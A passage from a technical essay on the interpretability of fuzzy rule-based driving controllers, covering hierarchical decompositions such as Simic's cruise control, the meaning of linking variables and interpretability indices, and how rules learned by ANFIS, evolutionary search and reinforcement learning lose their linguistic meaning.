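| Safe distance | Driving mode (3), weather (2), speed (3) | Safe distance | 18 |
| Distance error | Safe distance (3), measured distance (3) | Distance error | 9 |
| Acceleration | Distance error (5), speed error (5) | Requested acceleration | 25 |
| Bend correction | Requested acceleration (5), steering angle (3) | Corrected acceleration and braking | 15 for each output |

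Simic counts 82 rules in the four subsystems, compared with 1,620 in a flat controller. Both totals count a rule once for each output it sets. But a reader has to understand a rule's conditions only once, even if it has two conclusions, such as "THEN the corrected acceleration is zero and the braking is hard". The flat controller has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 810 distinct sets of conditions, and the four subsystems have 18 + 9 + 25 + 15 = 67. The reduction by this count is about twelvefold instead of twentyfold, which is still large.

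The split also helps an engineer locate faults after a test drive. A log might record a safe distance of 70 metres, a measured distance of 58 metres, a distance error of −12 metres, a requested acceleration of −1 m/s² and a corrected acceleration of −0.8 m/s². If 70 metres looks wrong for the conditions, the fault lies in the safe-distance subsystem, and the engineer has 18 rules to check instead of 810.

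### Inspecting the four parts

Such a check would reveal a fault at low speeds. Simic defines three fuzzy sets for speed: slow has degree 1 up to 60 km/h and falls to 0 at 80, OK is a triangle from 60 to 100 with its peak at 80, and the set for high speeds rises from 0 at 80 to 1 at 100 and stays there. The degrees don't change below 60 km/h, so in a given mode and weather the safe distance is the same at 20 km/h as at 60. A driver who keeps a two-second gap would leave about 11 metres at 20 km/h and 33 metres at 60. Simic describes the safe distance as growing with speed, but with these sets it can grow only between 60 and 100 km/h. A flat controller with the same sets would have the same fault, but the engineer would have to find it in a table that mixes speed with five other inputs.

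The split itself also causes faults. Weather is an input only to the safe-distance subsystem, so it can change the requested acceleration only by changing the safe distance. The bend-correction subsystem receives just that request and the steering angle. For the same two inputs, it applies the same correction on wet and dry roads, although a wet road leaves less grip for accelerating and turning at once. The correction is also the same at 40 km/h and 100 km/h, although the bend needs about six times as much grip at the higher speed, because sideways acceleration at a fixed steering angle grows roughly with the square of the speed.

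These omissions are easy to see in a diagram of the four subsystems, which is an advantage of the design, but nobody would notice them by reading the 15 correction rules one after another, because each rule is reasonable by itself. Repairing them would also take fairly few extra sets of conditions. Adding weather to the bend correction would raise it from 15 sets to 30, and adding speed as well would raise it to 90. The whole controller would then have 142, still far below 810.

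The distance-error subsystem uses nine fuzzy rules to subtract the safe distance from the measured distance, which Simic presents as a novelty of the design. At best, the rules reproduce the subtraction exactly. With evenly spaced triangular sets, the same spacing for both distances, membership degrees combined by multiplication, and a weighted average for the output, the three-by-three table needs exactly five different conclusions, and its output equals the difference everywhere within the range of the sets. With other sets or another kind of defuzzification, the result is only approximately right. Simic checks one point, where both distances are 70 metres and the error is correctly 0. To check the rest, a reader has to compare the control surface with a flat plane, whereas ordinary subtraction needs no such check. The controller computes its speed error by ordinary subtraction, though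 Simic plans to replace that with fuzzy rules too.

To follow a decision from one subsystem to the next, a reader also needs each term to mean the same thing as an output and as an input. The distance error and the requested acceleration meet this requirement, with the same five terms, from very negative to very positive, in both roles. The safe distance is more confusing because its terms as an input to the distance-error subsystem are P for "low", Z for "OK" and N for "higher". Elsewhere these letters stand for positive, zero and negative, so "safe distance is N" looks like a small or negative distance but means a large one. The letters presumably describe the effect on the distance error, which becomes more negative as the safe distance grows.

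The subsystems' fuzzy sets would have to match in definition as well as name, because the receiving subsystem gets a number and applies its own fuzzy sets to it. If "OK" peaked at 70 metres in one subsystem and at 50 metres in the other, the software would run without an error, but the reader would follow the wrong rules.

The most worrying case is hard deceleration at full steering angle. Simic writes that the corrected acceleration is 0 when the steering angle is extreme, such as 30 degrees, and makes no exception for negative requests. This is sensible when a driver wants to speed up in a tight bend. But if the car ahead stops in the bend and the acceleration subsystem requests −5 m/s², the correction changes the request to 0, and only the separate braking output can slow the car. Simic writes that the controller does not brake when the requested acceleration is positive and brakes harder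 as the requested deceleration grows, but does not mention the steering angle. If braking does not depend on the angle, the controller outputs zero acceleration and hard braking together, and the software below it has to give priority to the brake. If the angle weakens the braking as well, the car may fail to stop. If 30 degrees refers to the front wheels, a car reaches that angle only at low speed, which limits the danger. Even so, the rule for very negative acceleration at a very large angle deserves a separate test, and an inspector can find it much faster among 15 rules than among 810.

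Simic did not test the controller in a simulated or real car. The evidence consists of the rules, the fuzzy sets and the control surfaces, and Simic leaves modelling the vehicle and fine-tuning the rules to later work. Simic therefore has not tested the claims that the design gives better control, closer to that of a human operator, and that it covers all road types and weather conditions. The second claim is also hard to accept because the controller has no input for the slope of the road.

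### What a chain cannot express

The trouble with wet bends is an instance of a general limit. Suppose that the right command depends on three inputs *x*, *y* and *z*. A flat rule base can contain any table *F*(*x*, *y*, *z*). A chain that combines *y* and *z* first can contain only functions of the form

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *g*(*x*, *h*(*y*, *z*)).

If *h* gives the same value for two different pairs of *y* and *z*, the command is the same for both pairs at every value of *x*. Take an invented case in which the gap is long and the ideal accelerations in m/s² are these:

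| Road surface | On a straight | In a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wet | 1 | 0 |

Suppose *h* computes the requested acceleration from the gap and the surface, and *g* corrects it for the bend. On a straight, the request should be 1 on both dry and wet roads. But if *h* returns 1 for both, *g* must also give the same output for both in the bend. The designer could avoid this by making *h* return 1 on a dry road and 0.99 on a wet one, and making *g* treat 0.99 as wet. This would work, but the intermediate variable would no longer be an acceleration in any normal sense, and a reader who took it for one would misunderstand the controller.

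The same limit applies to tables of terms. For each combination of terms on *y* and *z*, the flat table has a row of conclusions, one for each term on *x*. Two combinations can share an intermediate term only if their rows are identical. With three terms on every variable and five possible conclusions, a chain with three intermediate terms can reproduce fewer than one in 190 million of the possible flat tables. That figure overstates the practical loss, because nearly all of those tables would make absurd controllers, and sensible ones are much more regular. Still, a designer can't assume a given table will fit a given chain.

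Wang showed in 1998 that hierarchical fuzzy systems are universal approximators, which means that they can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. This result assumes that the designer can choose the subsystems freely and use as many terms as necessary, so it does not guarantee the same accuracy for a particular chain with its inputs in a fixed order and five terms on each connection. Ojha and colleagues, again drawing on Torra, write more cautiously that some functions cannot be decomposed, in which case a hierarchical design may not be possible.

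### Splitting without changing the behaviour

*Generating Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (Vlček, 2005) describes how to split a finished flat rule base into subsystems without changing any output. The designer first chooses the layout of the subsystems. An algorithm then collects the combinations of conditions that belong to the first subsystem, removes duplicates and gives each remaining combination its own label. It replaces those conditions in the original rules with the labels, then merges labels when the distinction between them makes no difference later.

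Vlček's example is a system that imitates the equation *y* = *x₁*(1 − *x₂*) + *x₃* for values between 0 and 1. Each input has two terms, called low and high here, and there are three possible conclusions, *b₁*, *b₂* and *b₃*. The eight flat rules fit into a table with one row for each combination of *x₁* and *x₂*:

| *x₁* | *x₂* | Conclusion if *x₃* is low | Conclusion if *x₃* is high |
|---|---|---|---|
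| Low | Low | *b₁* | *b₂* |
| Low | High | *b₁* | *b₂* |
| High | Low | *b₂* | *b₃* |
| High | High | *b₁* | *b₂* |

Giving every row its own label produces four rules in the first subsystem and eight in the second, so the split system has 12 rules at first instead of eight. Three of the rows are identical, so the algorithm merges their labels into *D₁* and keeps *D₂* for the row with high *x₁* and low *x₂*. Each subsystem then has four rules, which brings the total back to eight, but the number of conditions falls from 24 to 16. The split also makes the structure of the equation visible, since one subsystem corresponds to *x₁*(1 − *x₂*) and the other adds *x₃*.

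The behaviour stays the same because the subsystems exchange rule strengths rather than a defuzzified number. Suppose the degree of "high" equals the input value and the three conclusions are 0, 1 and 2. For inputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, *D₂* has strength 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and *D₁* has the remaining 0.44. Combining these with *x₃* gives strengths of 0.264 for *b₁*, 0.512 for *b₂* and 0.224 for *b₃*, and an output of 0.96. The eight flat rules give the same strengths, and the equation also gives 0.96.

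Merging two labels is safe only when neither label's rules change the output for the other. If the flat rule base has gaps, merging can create rules for combinations that previously had none. Vlček considers the change usually insignificant. In a car, however, such a rule would issue a command that nobody wrote for a situation the original rules didn't cover, so an engineer should review each one. If merging would produce two rules with the same conditions but different conclusions, the method keeps the labels separate.

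The number of rules saved depends on how many rows are identical. Adding a third input for wet or dry road to the nine-rule distance controller doubles it to 18 rules. If the wet-road command depends only on the dry-road command, the nine combinations of gap and relative speed need five labels, one for each different output in the original table. The split controller then has 9 + 5 × 2 = 19 rules, one more than the unsplit controller. If the controller must also be more cautious in rain when the car is closing, the Short/Steady and Right/Closing cells, which both contain −1.5, need separate labels, and the total rises to 9 + 6 × 2 = 21.

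The method also starts from a flat rule base, so it suits rules that an algorithm has generated from data, as in Vlček's example, but does not help a designer who wants to avoid writing 15,625 rules by hand. The labels only name rows that happen to agree, so Vlček leaves open whether an expert could give them a physical meaning.

### Merging connected rule bases into one

Alexander Gegov of the University of Portsmouth has worked in the opposite direction, from connected rule bases to a single system. In *Fuzzy Networks for Complex Systems* (2010), he introduced the fuzzy network, in which the nodes are rule bases and the connections carry outputs from one node to the inputs of another. Simic's controller has this form. In *Rule base identification in fuzzy networks by Boolean matrix equations*, Gegov, Petrov and Gegov hold that any such network has an equivalent single fuzzy system, obtained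 by composing the nodes.

The composition works on the words of the rules. In Vlček's example, "IF *x₁* is high and *x₂* is low THEN *z* is *D₂*" and "IF *z* is *D₂* and *x₃* is high THEN *y* is *b₃*" combine into "IF *x₁* is high and *x₂* is low and *x₃* is high THEN *y* is *b₃*". To do this systematically, Gegov writes each rule base as a Boolean matrix, a grid of zeros and ones. Each row can represent a combination of input terms and each column an output term, with a one wherever a rule connects them. Merging two nodes is then an operation on their matrices, and repeating it reduces a whole network to one rule base. Petrov and Gegov's *Fuzzy Network Operations* provides MATLAB files for these operations.

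Merging brings back all the rules that the split avoided, but people can still read the small rule bases while a program searches the merged one. For Simic's controller, the merged rule base would have 810 sets of conditions, and a program could list every one in which the gap is too short and the controller still does not brake. It could also list all pairs that differ only in the weather and have the same conclusions, which would expose the problem with wet bends. *Linguistic composition based modelling by fuzzy networks with modular rule bases* (2015) claims that the approach makes models much more transparent, with accuracy comparable to established methods. The fields of application it lists, transport and retail management, are quite different from driving, where a controller has to react many times a second.

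A merged table describes a controller like Simic's only approximately, because it links the subsystems through terms, while the running software passes numbers between them. Suppose that half the rule strength in the acceleration subsystem supports "very negative" and half supports "zero". Defuzzification turns this into a number halfway between them, and the bend-correction subsystem may classify that number as fully "negative", a term that none of the active rules contained. The merged rule base would instead blend the conclusions for "very negative" and "zero", so its command can differ from the running controller's. An engineer who searches the merged table for dangerous cases therefore still has to run the connected controller on the cases found and on some others.

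## Do the variables that link the subsystems mean anything to a reader?

Splitting a rule base makes each part short, but a reader can understand a part only if they know what its inputs mean. A person can see or measure the gap and the steering angle, but an intermediate variable exists only because the designer split the rule base at that point, and it may not correspond to anything on the road.

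In an invented example, the final subsystem has nine rules, including "IF *u* is High AND the steering angle is Large THEN accelerate at −2 m/s²". A reader can still check that the rule table has no empty cells, but can't use the check that caught the wrong sign in the nine-rule distance controller. That check relied on knowing that a shorter gap calls for more braking, and a reader who doesn't know what *u* is can't tell whether the acceleration should rise or fall with it.

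### How nine rules can stand for 81

Magdalena (2019) argues in *Semantic interpretability in hierarchical fuzzy systems* that having fewer rules makes a decomposed rule base more interpretable only if the intermediate variables that link its subsystems have a meaning of their own.

Counting the rules that a reader has to combine supports the argument. Suppose a controller has four inputs (the gap, the relative speed, the wetness of the road and its slope), each with three terms. A flat rule base needs 81 rules. In a parallel layout, one subsystem turns the gap and relative speed into *u*, another turns wetness and slope into *v*, and a third turns *u* and *v* into an acceleration. Each subsystem has nine rules, so the total is 27.

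Now consider the rule "IF *u* is Low AND *v* is High THEN brake gently". If *u* and *v* have no meaning apart from the rules that produce them, the reader has to look up every rule that concludes "*u* is Low" and every rule that concludes "*v* is High". If there are four of the former and two of the latter, this one rule stands for 4 × 2 = 8 rules about the gap, relative speed, wetness and slope. In general, if *aᵢ* rules conclude with term *i* of *u* and *bⱼ* rules with term *j* of *v*, the nine rules of the last subsystem stand for

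(*a₁* + *a₂* + *a₃*) × (*b₁* + *b₂* + *b₃*) = 9 × 9 = 81 rules,

which is as many as the flat rule base had.

A reader can, however, judge the rule without looking anything up if *u* is the deceleration needed to avoid hitting the car ahead and *v* is the hardest deceleration the road allows, both in m/s². The rule then reads "IF the needed deceleration is Low AND the available deceleration is High THEN brake gently". Someone else can separately check whether the other two subsystems estimate those decelerations well. Magdalena calls such a design a semantically decouplable hierarchy, which roughly means that a person can understand each subsystem by itself. The interpretability of such a hierarchy follows directly from that of its subsystems, and Magdalena measures it by combining their individual scores.

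Gegov, in *From Fuzzy Systems to Fuzzy Networks*, seems to take the opposite view. He calls a single large rule base a "black box" and a network of smaller ones a "white box" because the network takes into account the connections within the process it models. The two views are compatible if the links in the network stand for real quantities in the process. But splitting a rule base into a chain of small ones merely to reduce the number of rules doesn't make it a white box.

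Magdalena's "only" is a little too strong, though. A reader can learn what *u* means from its nine rules once, without going back to them every time it appears. Names also matter less for tracing a single decision, because only a few short rules in each subsystem are active at once. The lack of meaningful names is most harmful when someone wants to know whether the rules are right.

### Metres and risk scores

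The safe distance in Simic's cruise control is a good linking variable because people can check it without knowing how the next subsystem uses it. At 100 km/h, a two-second gap is about 56 metres. If the safe-distance subsystem gave 20 metres on a wet road at that speed, a driving instructor could tell at once that it was wrong. For the same reason, people can easily see that the subsystem fails to shorten the distance at speeds below 60 km/h.

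If the first subsystem instead returned a "risk" of 0.7, a reader would recognize the word but not know whether the number was a crash probability, a position on a scale the designer made up, or a rank among recorded situations. If it were a position on a made-up scale, no measurement could show that it should have been 0.5. The designer of the next subsystem could also compensate for risk values that were too high by making the car brake less at each value. A reader would then have to judge the two subsystems together, because neither would be right or wrong by itself.

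A designer can often replace such a score with a physical quantity. If the lead car holds its speed, the constant deceleration needed to avoid hitting it is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. A car closing at 10 m/s with 25 metres left must brake at 2 m/s², which an engineer can compare with what the brakes can do. A variable with a physical unit can still mislead the reader, as in the earlier example of a chain, where a "requested acceleration" of 0.99 m/s² actually indicates a wet road.

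### Following a direction through the chain

Even a risk score is partly readable if the reader knows whether it rises or falls as each input changes. A subsystem is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, either never lowers the output or never raises it. If "risk" never falls when the gap shrinks or the closing speed grows, a higher value at least means a more urgent situation.

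Monotone subsystems also let a reader draw conclusions about the whole chain. In a controller of Simic's type, worse weather should lengthen the safe distance, making the distance error more negative and so lowering the requested acceleration and then the corrected acceleration. If each step holds for all values of the other inputs, worse weather can never make the car accelerate harder. In the notation used earlier for a chain, if *h* never falls as *y* rises and *g* never falls as *h* rises, then *F* never falls as *y* rises. The same is true of *F* if *h* never rises as *y* rises and *g* never rises as *h* rises.

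The reader can check this one subsystem at a time. For the 25-rule acceleration subsystem, comparing the 40 pairs of neighbouring cells is enough if its sets and arithmetic meet the conditions that made twelve comparisons enough for the nine-rule controller. If an input affects the output by more than one route, every route must also change the output in the same direction.

Simic's bend correction, as he describes it, does not meet this condition. A large steering angle brings the corrected acceleration to zero, which lowers a positive request but raises a negative one. A general statement such as "more steering means less acceleration" is therefore false for this subsystem, and the reader has to examine combinations of inputs instead of following one direction of effect through the chain. This is not always a mistake, because some correct control laws are not monotone.

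### Two situations, one number

A linking variable can have a clear meaning, a unit and a reliable direction and still leave out something important. Suppose the nine-rule distance controller becomes the first subsystem of a larger controller, and a second subsystem adjusts its acceleration for wet roads. Here are three situations that the first subsystem might face:

| Situation | *e* (m) | *r* (m/s) | First subsystem's output (m/s²) |
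|---|---|---|---|
| Too close, gap steady | −10 | 0 | 0.075 × (−10) = −0.75 |
| Right gap, closing fast | 0 | −2.5 | 0.3 × (−2.5) = −0.75 |
| Somewhat close, closing slowly | −6 | −1 | −0.45 − 0.30 = −0.75 |

The gap stays the same in the "too close" case but shrinks by 2.5 metres every second in the "closing fast" case. On a wet road, a designer might want to keep the command at −0.75 in the "too close" case, since there is time to drop back gently, but strengthen it to −1.25 in the "closing fast" case. If the second subsystem receives only the acceleration and the wetness, no set of rules can do this, because its inputs are the same in both cases.

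Passing rule strengths instead of the number would not help here. In both cases, half of the total strength supports −1.5 and half supports 0, because the Short/Steady and Right/Closing cells contain the same acceleration. The designer could feed the relative speed into the second subsystem as well. But with five terms for the requested acceleration, two for wetness and three for relative speed, that subsystem alone would need 30 rules, more than the 18 in a flat controller with the three original inputs.

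Another solution is to give the two cells different labels. Razak's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Towards Designing and Measuring Interpretable Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems*, describes a method by Lee and colleagues that generates such labels. Their example has three inputs with three terms each, which needs 27 rules in a flat system. In the split version, nine rules turn the first two inputs into a label from A to E, and 15 more turn the label and the third input into the output. That makes 24 rules, only three fewer than the flat system.

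The labels in that example describe only what the second subsystem will output. E means that the output will be negative whatever the third input is. C means that the output will be positive if the third input is zero, and zero otherwise. A reader who sees "THEN the label is C" in the first subsystem learns nothing about the world, and can't understand that rule without knowing how the second subsystem uses the label.

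Razak notes that the researchers did not explain whether the designs he reviewed, including the layout that uses intermediate outputs only in THEN-parts, were also more interpretable. An algorithm by Benítez and Casillas creates no artificial linking variables, so every variable in the rules belongs to the original problem. However, Razak cautions that their claim of good interpretability holds only for their own application.

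### What happens to a trace

In the "somewhat close" case, an engineer tracing the decision across a link finds these strengths in the first subsystem: 0.06 for Short and Closing, 0.24 for Short and Steady, 0.14 for Right and Closing, and 0.56 for Right and Steady. Defuzzification reduces these to −0.75 m/s². The second subsystem then applies its own fuzzy sets to that number (fuzzification). If it has triangular sets for hard braking, gentle braking and holding speed, with peaks at −3, −1.5 and 0, then −0.75 counts as both gentle braking and holding speed, each to degree 0.5.

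The small amount of support for −3 has disappeared. A rule in the second subsystem that begins "IF the request is hard braking AND the road is wet" gets strength 0, even though a rule for braking at 3 m/s² was active in the first subsystem. The trace is still complete, and the engineer can check every step of the arithmetic, but only a number connects the two lists of active rules.

Passing the request through a second subsystem makes it harder to say how much each of the original rules contributed to the final command. The Short and Closing rule contributes 0.06 × (−3) = −0.18 m/s² to the request. If the second subsystem multiplies requests by 1.4 on a wet road, that becomes about −0.25 m/s² in the final command. A real subsystem seldom multiplies by a constant, so the engineer would have to work out how its output changes with the request near each operating point, and repeat this for every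 later subsystem.

Designers can avoid the repeated conversion. *A simplified implementation of hierarchical fuzzy systems* (2019) removes fuzzification and defuzzification from the middle layers and keeps only rule evaluation. The aim was to reduce computation, but passing terms directly between subsystems, as in Vlček's method, also makes a trace easier to follow in words. However, a log would then contain "medium to degree 0.6, long to degree 0.4" instead of a safe distance of 62 metres, and a driving instructor would find those degrees much harder to check.

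### Scoring a decomposed rule base

Razak and colleagues adapted two interpretability indices to decomposed rule bases in 2017. They score each subsystem separately, average the scores within each layer, and then combine the layers in a weighted sum:

*H* = *l₁* × (average score in layer 1) + *l₂* × (average score in layer 2) + …

The weights *l* add up to 1. They fall with depth because designers usually put the most influential inputs first, though Razak's thesis cites work that found no general way to tell which inputs those are. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3 for two layers, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three.

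The flat version of the seesaw controller scores 0.011 on the Nauck index. The three subsystems of the decomposed version score 0.083, 0.083 and 0.194, which gives the parallel layout a score of 2/3 × 0.083 + 1/3 × 0.194 = 0.120. The serial layout scores 0.102. The other index, the Fuzzy index, is itself the output of a rule base decomposed into four parts. Its intermediate variables include the "dimension" and "complexity" of the rule base being scored, which are abstract scores like "risk".

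Because the weights add up to 1, a chain of fifty identical nine-rule subsystems gets the same score as one such subsystem. Renaming "safe distance" as *u* does not change the score either. In Magdalena's terms, combining subsystem scores makes sense if the hierarchy is semantically decouplable, but the index does not check whether it is.

### What practitioners preferred

In *Towards a Framework for Capturing Interpretability of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (2020, journal issue 2021), Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues turned the index into a framework with adjustable parts and asked practitioners to help set them. At a 2017 fuzzy systems conference in Naples, 25 participants, from doctoral students to full professors, ranked three versions of a system that identifies iris flowers from the length and width of their sepals and petals. Each version had an A4 card showing its layout, fuzzy sets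 and full list of rules.

| Version | Rules with 2 terms | Average rank | Rules with 3 terms | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 16 | 2.3 | 81 | 2.4 |
| Parallel | 12 | 1.3 | 27 | 1.4 |
| Serial | 12 | 2.5 | 27 | 2.2 |

Of the 25 participants, 19 ranked the parallel version first with two terms and 18 did with three. The serial version has the same number of rules, so the number of rules cannot explain why they preferred the parallel one. Several participants said it was more intuitive to classify sepals and petals separately, and the study attributes the preference to this natural structure, not to parallel layouts as such. The serial version in Razak's thesis has a linking variable called "Sepal_Petal", which mixes the two. This is the best evidence here for Magdalena's view, although the two versions differ in layout as well as in the meaning of their links.

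The Fuzzy index only partly matched these preferences. With two terms, the parallel version scored 0.628, the serial one 0.620 and the flat one 0.500, but participants ranked the serial version slightly below the flat one. With three terms, the parallel and serial versions both scored 0.493, so the index did not reflect the participants' clearest preference.

For a second experiment, 40 people compared versions of a controller for a rotary crane in an online survey. The crane has six inputs, and the team made twelve versions with between one and five subsystems. Participants saw only the layouts and the structure of the rules. For each of 20 pairs, they chose the more interpretable version or called the two equal. Razak and colleagues then counted how many participants agreed with the index under various settings. Their published counts allow a comparison with random guessing and with the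 best possible result:

| Way of choosing an answer | Average number of participants in agreement, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the three answers | 13.33 |
| Average within layers, weights falling with depth | 13.85 |
| Smallest score within layers, weights falling with depth | 15.45 |
| Average within layers, weights rising with depth | 16.90 |
| Most popular answer for every pair | 19.95 |

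The original settings were hardly better than guessing. The best were fairly close to the maximum, but the maximum is low because the participants disagreed so much with each other. Razak and colleagues tentatively recommend using the smallest score within each layer together with weights that rise with depth. They tested the two only separately. Combining them, using the published subsystem scores, raises the average to 17.60. But this result comes from the same answers that guided the choice of settings, so a new group of participants might agree with the index less often.

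Some individual comparisons count against the idea that splitting a controller further makes it more readable. Participants preferred the flat version to one two-part version by 21 votes to 11 and to another by 20 to 12. They also preferred a three-part version to a four-part one by 25 to 11. In each of these pairs, the more finely split version scored higher on the index under every setting. Participants preferred the version with more parts in other pairs, so they were not against splitting in general. According to the study, the crane's variables have less meaning than those of the iris example. This may have put participants off the split versions, but the study did not test it by varying the meaning of the linking variables.

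In both experiments, participants gave their opinions about which system looked more interpretable. They did not have to predict an output, find a faulty rule or explain a decision. The participants in Naples were specialists in fuzzy systems, so a safety assessor or a driver might well have judged the cards differently.

### Guidelines for designers

In a thesis, Razak calls the lack of physical meaning in intermediate variables a very important issue but leaves it to future work, and uses only examples in which every variable already has a clear meaning. Doctors and nurses helped supply meaningful intermediate variables for a system designed to support decisions about oxygen in neonatal intensive care. Automotive engineers could ask driving instructors or brake specialists to help identify such variables before deciding where to split a rule base.

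The thesis gives five guidelines, on the choice of layout, simple and readable subsystems, the meaning of intermediate variables, the use of meaningful variables to link subsystems, and the construction of the rules. The third and fourth concern what the variables mean, which the index does not measure. *A Comprehensive Guideline to Design Interpretable Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems* (Razak, Garibaldi and Wagner, 2024) also presents five guidelines, presumably developed from the same ones, and demonstrates them on the iris example.

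None of this work tested a driving controller. The entry for *Towards a framework for capturing interpretability of hierarchical fuzzy systems* in Britain's 2021 research assessment lists neonatal care, early diagnosis of heart disease, career advice and software engineering as applications. A direct test for driving would be easy to run. Two groups of engineers could read the same rules for a cruise controller split into subsystems, with the linking variable named "safe distance in metres" for one group and *u* for the other, and then predict when the car will brake.

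## Do fuzzy rules stay readable when they are learned from data?

A designer who writes fuzzy rules by hand chooses the words first and then defines a fuzzy set to fit each one. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers that define these sets but leaves the words unchanged, so after training, "short" may refer to gaps that no driver would call short.

### Gradient tuning

The best-known method is ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), which Jang published in 1993. It treats a Takagi-Sugeno system as a small network whose adjustable numbers are the centres and widths of the fuzzy sets and the conclusions of the rules. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, build on its training cycle, which runs roughly like this:

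1. The designer picks starting sets, either by spacing them evenly or by running a clustering algorithm, which looks for groups of similar examples in the data.
2. The software holds the sets still, calculates the strength of every rule for every recorded example, and solves for the conclusions with the smallest squared error. One calculation is enough (least squares), because the output is a weighted sum of the conclusions.
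3. The software then holds the conclusions still, works out how the error would change if each set moved or widened slightly, and shifts every set a little in the direction that lowers the error.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the error on examples kept out of the training stops falling.

### How "short" and "right" lose their meaning

An invented example shows how this cycle can affect what the words mean. A distance controller has only two terms, Short and Right, for gap errors *e* between −20 and 0 metres when both vehicles travel at the same speed. The recorded driver brakes by 0.075 m/s² for every metre that the gap is too short. Each term's set is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a width *σ* of 10 metres, initially centred at −20 for Short and 0 for Right.

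With two such curves, the share of Right in the total rule strength is

1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*e* − *m*))), with *k* = (centre of Right − centre of Short)/*σ*²,

where *m* is the midpoint between the centres. This is an S-shaped curve, but the recorded driving is a straight line. An S-curve is straightest near its middle, so the fit improves if the centres move together, which stretches the curve until only its middle part covers the data. The stretched curve is also flatter, and least squares makes up for that by moving the two conclusions apart:

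| Centre of Short (m) | Centre of Right (m) | Conclusion for Short (m/s²) | Conclusion for Right (m/s²) | Typical error (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | −1.69 | 0.19 | 0.043 |
| −15 | −5 | −2.35 | 0.85 | 0.013 |
| −12 | −8 | −4.54 | 3.04 | 0.002 |

The typical error, measured as the root mean square at five gap errors from −20 to 0, falls by a factor of about twenty, but the labels "Short" and "Right" lose nearly all their meaning. In the last row, a gap that is 12 metres too short is Short to degree 1 and Right to degree 0.92, while a gap that is exactly right is Right only to degree 0.73 and Short to degree 0.49. The two rules therefore largely cancel out and the output stays between −1.5 and 0, although someone reading them one at a time would expect hard braking when the gap is short and brisk acceleration when it is right.

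The sets can also change places. Step 3 moves the centres in jumps, and a jump that is too long might move Short to −8 and Right to −12. Step 2 would then swap the conclusions, and the error would stay the same. The printed rule would read "IF the gap is Short THEN accelerate at 3.04 m/s²". Renaming the sets in order of their centres fixes this but doesn't reduce the overlap.

### Conclusions that are formulas

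In ANFIS, a rule's conclusion is often a formula based on the inputs, so the reader has to do arithmetic. Worse, the coefficients don't necessarily describe how the car reacts.

Suppose Short falls in a straight line from 1 at −20 metres to 0 at 0 metres, and Right rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. Each of these pairs of conclusions makes the car accelerate at exactly 0.075*e*:

| IF the gap is Short THEN accelerate at | IF the gap is Right THEN accelerate at |
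|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.075*e* | 0.075*e* |
| −2.5 − 0.05*e* | −0.05*e* |

At *e* = −10, for example, both rules in the last row have strength 0.5. Their conclusions are −2 and 0.5, so the output is −0.75.

The car brakes more as the gap shrinks, even though each formula in the last row, taken alone, makes it brake less. This happens because the blend shifts from the second formula towards the first, which is 2.5 m/s² lower. The first rule would read "if the gap is short, brake at 2.5 m/s², minus 0.05 for every metre too close", which is arithmetically correct but describes the car's behaviour very badly. Recorded driving cannot be used to choose between the three pairs, since all three give identical outputs.

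*FRULER* (2015), which describes a method for learning fuzzy rules with an evolutionary algorithm, is more favourable to linear conclusions. It argues that they make the relationship between inputs and output easy to understand. This is true where one rule acts almost alone or where neighbouring rules have similar coefficients, but ordinary training doesn't ensure either condition.

### Evolutionary search

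Evolutionary search needs no gradient, so it can change the list of rules as well as the numbers. It starts with a population of rough rule bases and scores each one on the data. It then keeps the best, combines their parts into new ones, adds small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, calls evolutionary algorithms a "big hammer", a general-purpose tool that fuzzy systems need because their structure is complicated.

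The search can also score readability, for example by counting rules. It then returns a range of rule bases, from short, less accurate ones to longer, more accurate ones, and the designer picks one. Khaled and colleagues accept that this approach suits fuzzy systems but note that it requires heavy computation.

How readable learned rules are depends largely on whether they all share the same fuzzy sets. *FRULER* distinguishes "linguistic" systems, whose rules share sets, from "approximative" ones, in which each rule has its own. If each rule had its own sets, nine rules with two conditions each would have 18 sets instead of six. "Short" might be centred at −15 metres in one rule and at −4 in the next, so nobody could arrange the rules in a table and check that braking weakens from one cell to the next.

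Rules can also come from another learned model. Romanov, Filippov and Yarushkina (2025), in *An Approach to Generating Fuzzy Rules for a Fuzzy Controller*, extracted them from a decision tree and used software to create the fuzzy sets and their labels. On average, the fuzzy version performed 2% worse than the tree on data about the density and viscosity of fluids.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries commands and receives a reward or a penalty for the result. Early fuzzy versions relied on experts to supply the sets and rules beforehand, according to *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025).

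Ishihara and Igarashi (2020), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Policy Represented by Fuzzy Rules*, applied the idea to car following. Their controller's two inputs are the gap, which is long or short relative to a target range, and the car's own speed, which is fast or slow relative to the car ahead. Each of the four combinations has five rules, one each for strong acceleration, weak acceleration, strong braking, weak braking and doing nothing. The 20 rules deliberately contradict each other. One rule is to accelerate hard when the gap is short and the car is fast, which is likely to cause a rear-end collision.

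The sets stay fixed, and the algorithm learns only a weight for each rule. During training the controller picks its commands partly at random and favours those that heavily weighted, active rules support. After each run, the basic method changes the weight of a rule by

learning rate × reward × sum over time of [rule strength × (fit of the chosen command − average fit)],

up to a constant factor, where "fit" is the degree to which a command belongs to the rule's conclusion. After a penalty, a rule loses weight if the chosen commands matched it better than average.

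The simulated lead car held a constant speed on a straight road. The following car had to enter the target range within 80 seconds and stay there until 110 seconds. Ishihara and Igarashi compared a reward made up only of penalties with one that also gave a bonus for reaching the range early. They trained each variant 10,000 times on 16 starting situations and tested the learned weights on 697 new ones.

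| Method | Reward | Solved all 16 | Also without oscillating | Also passed all 697 tests without oscillating |
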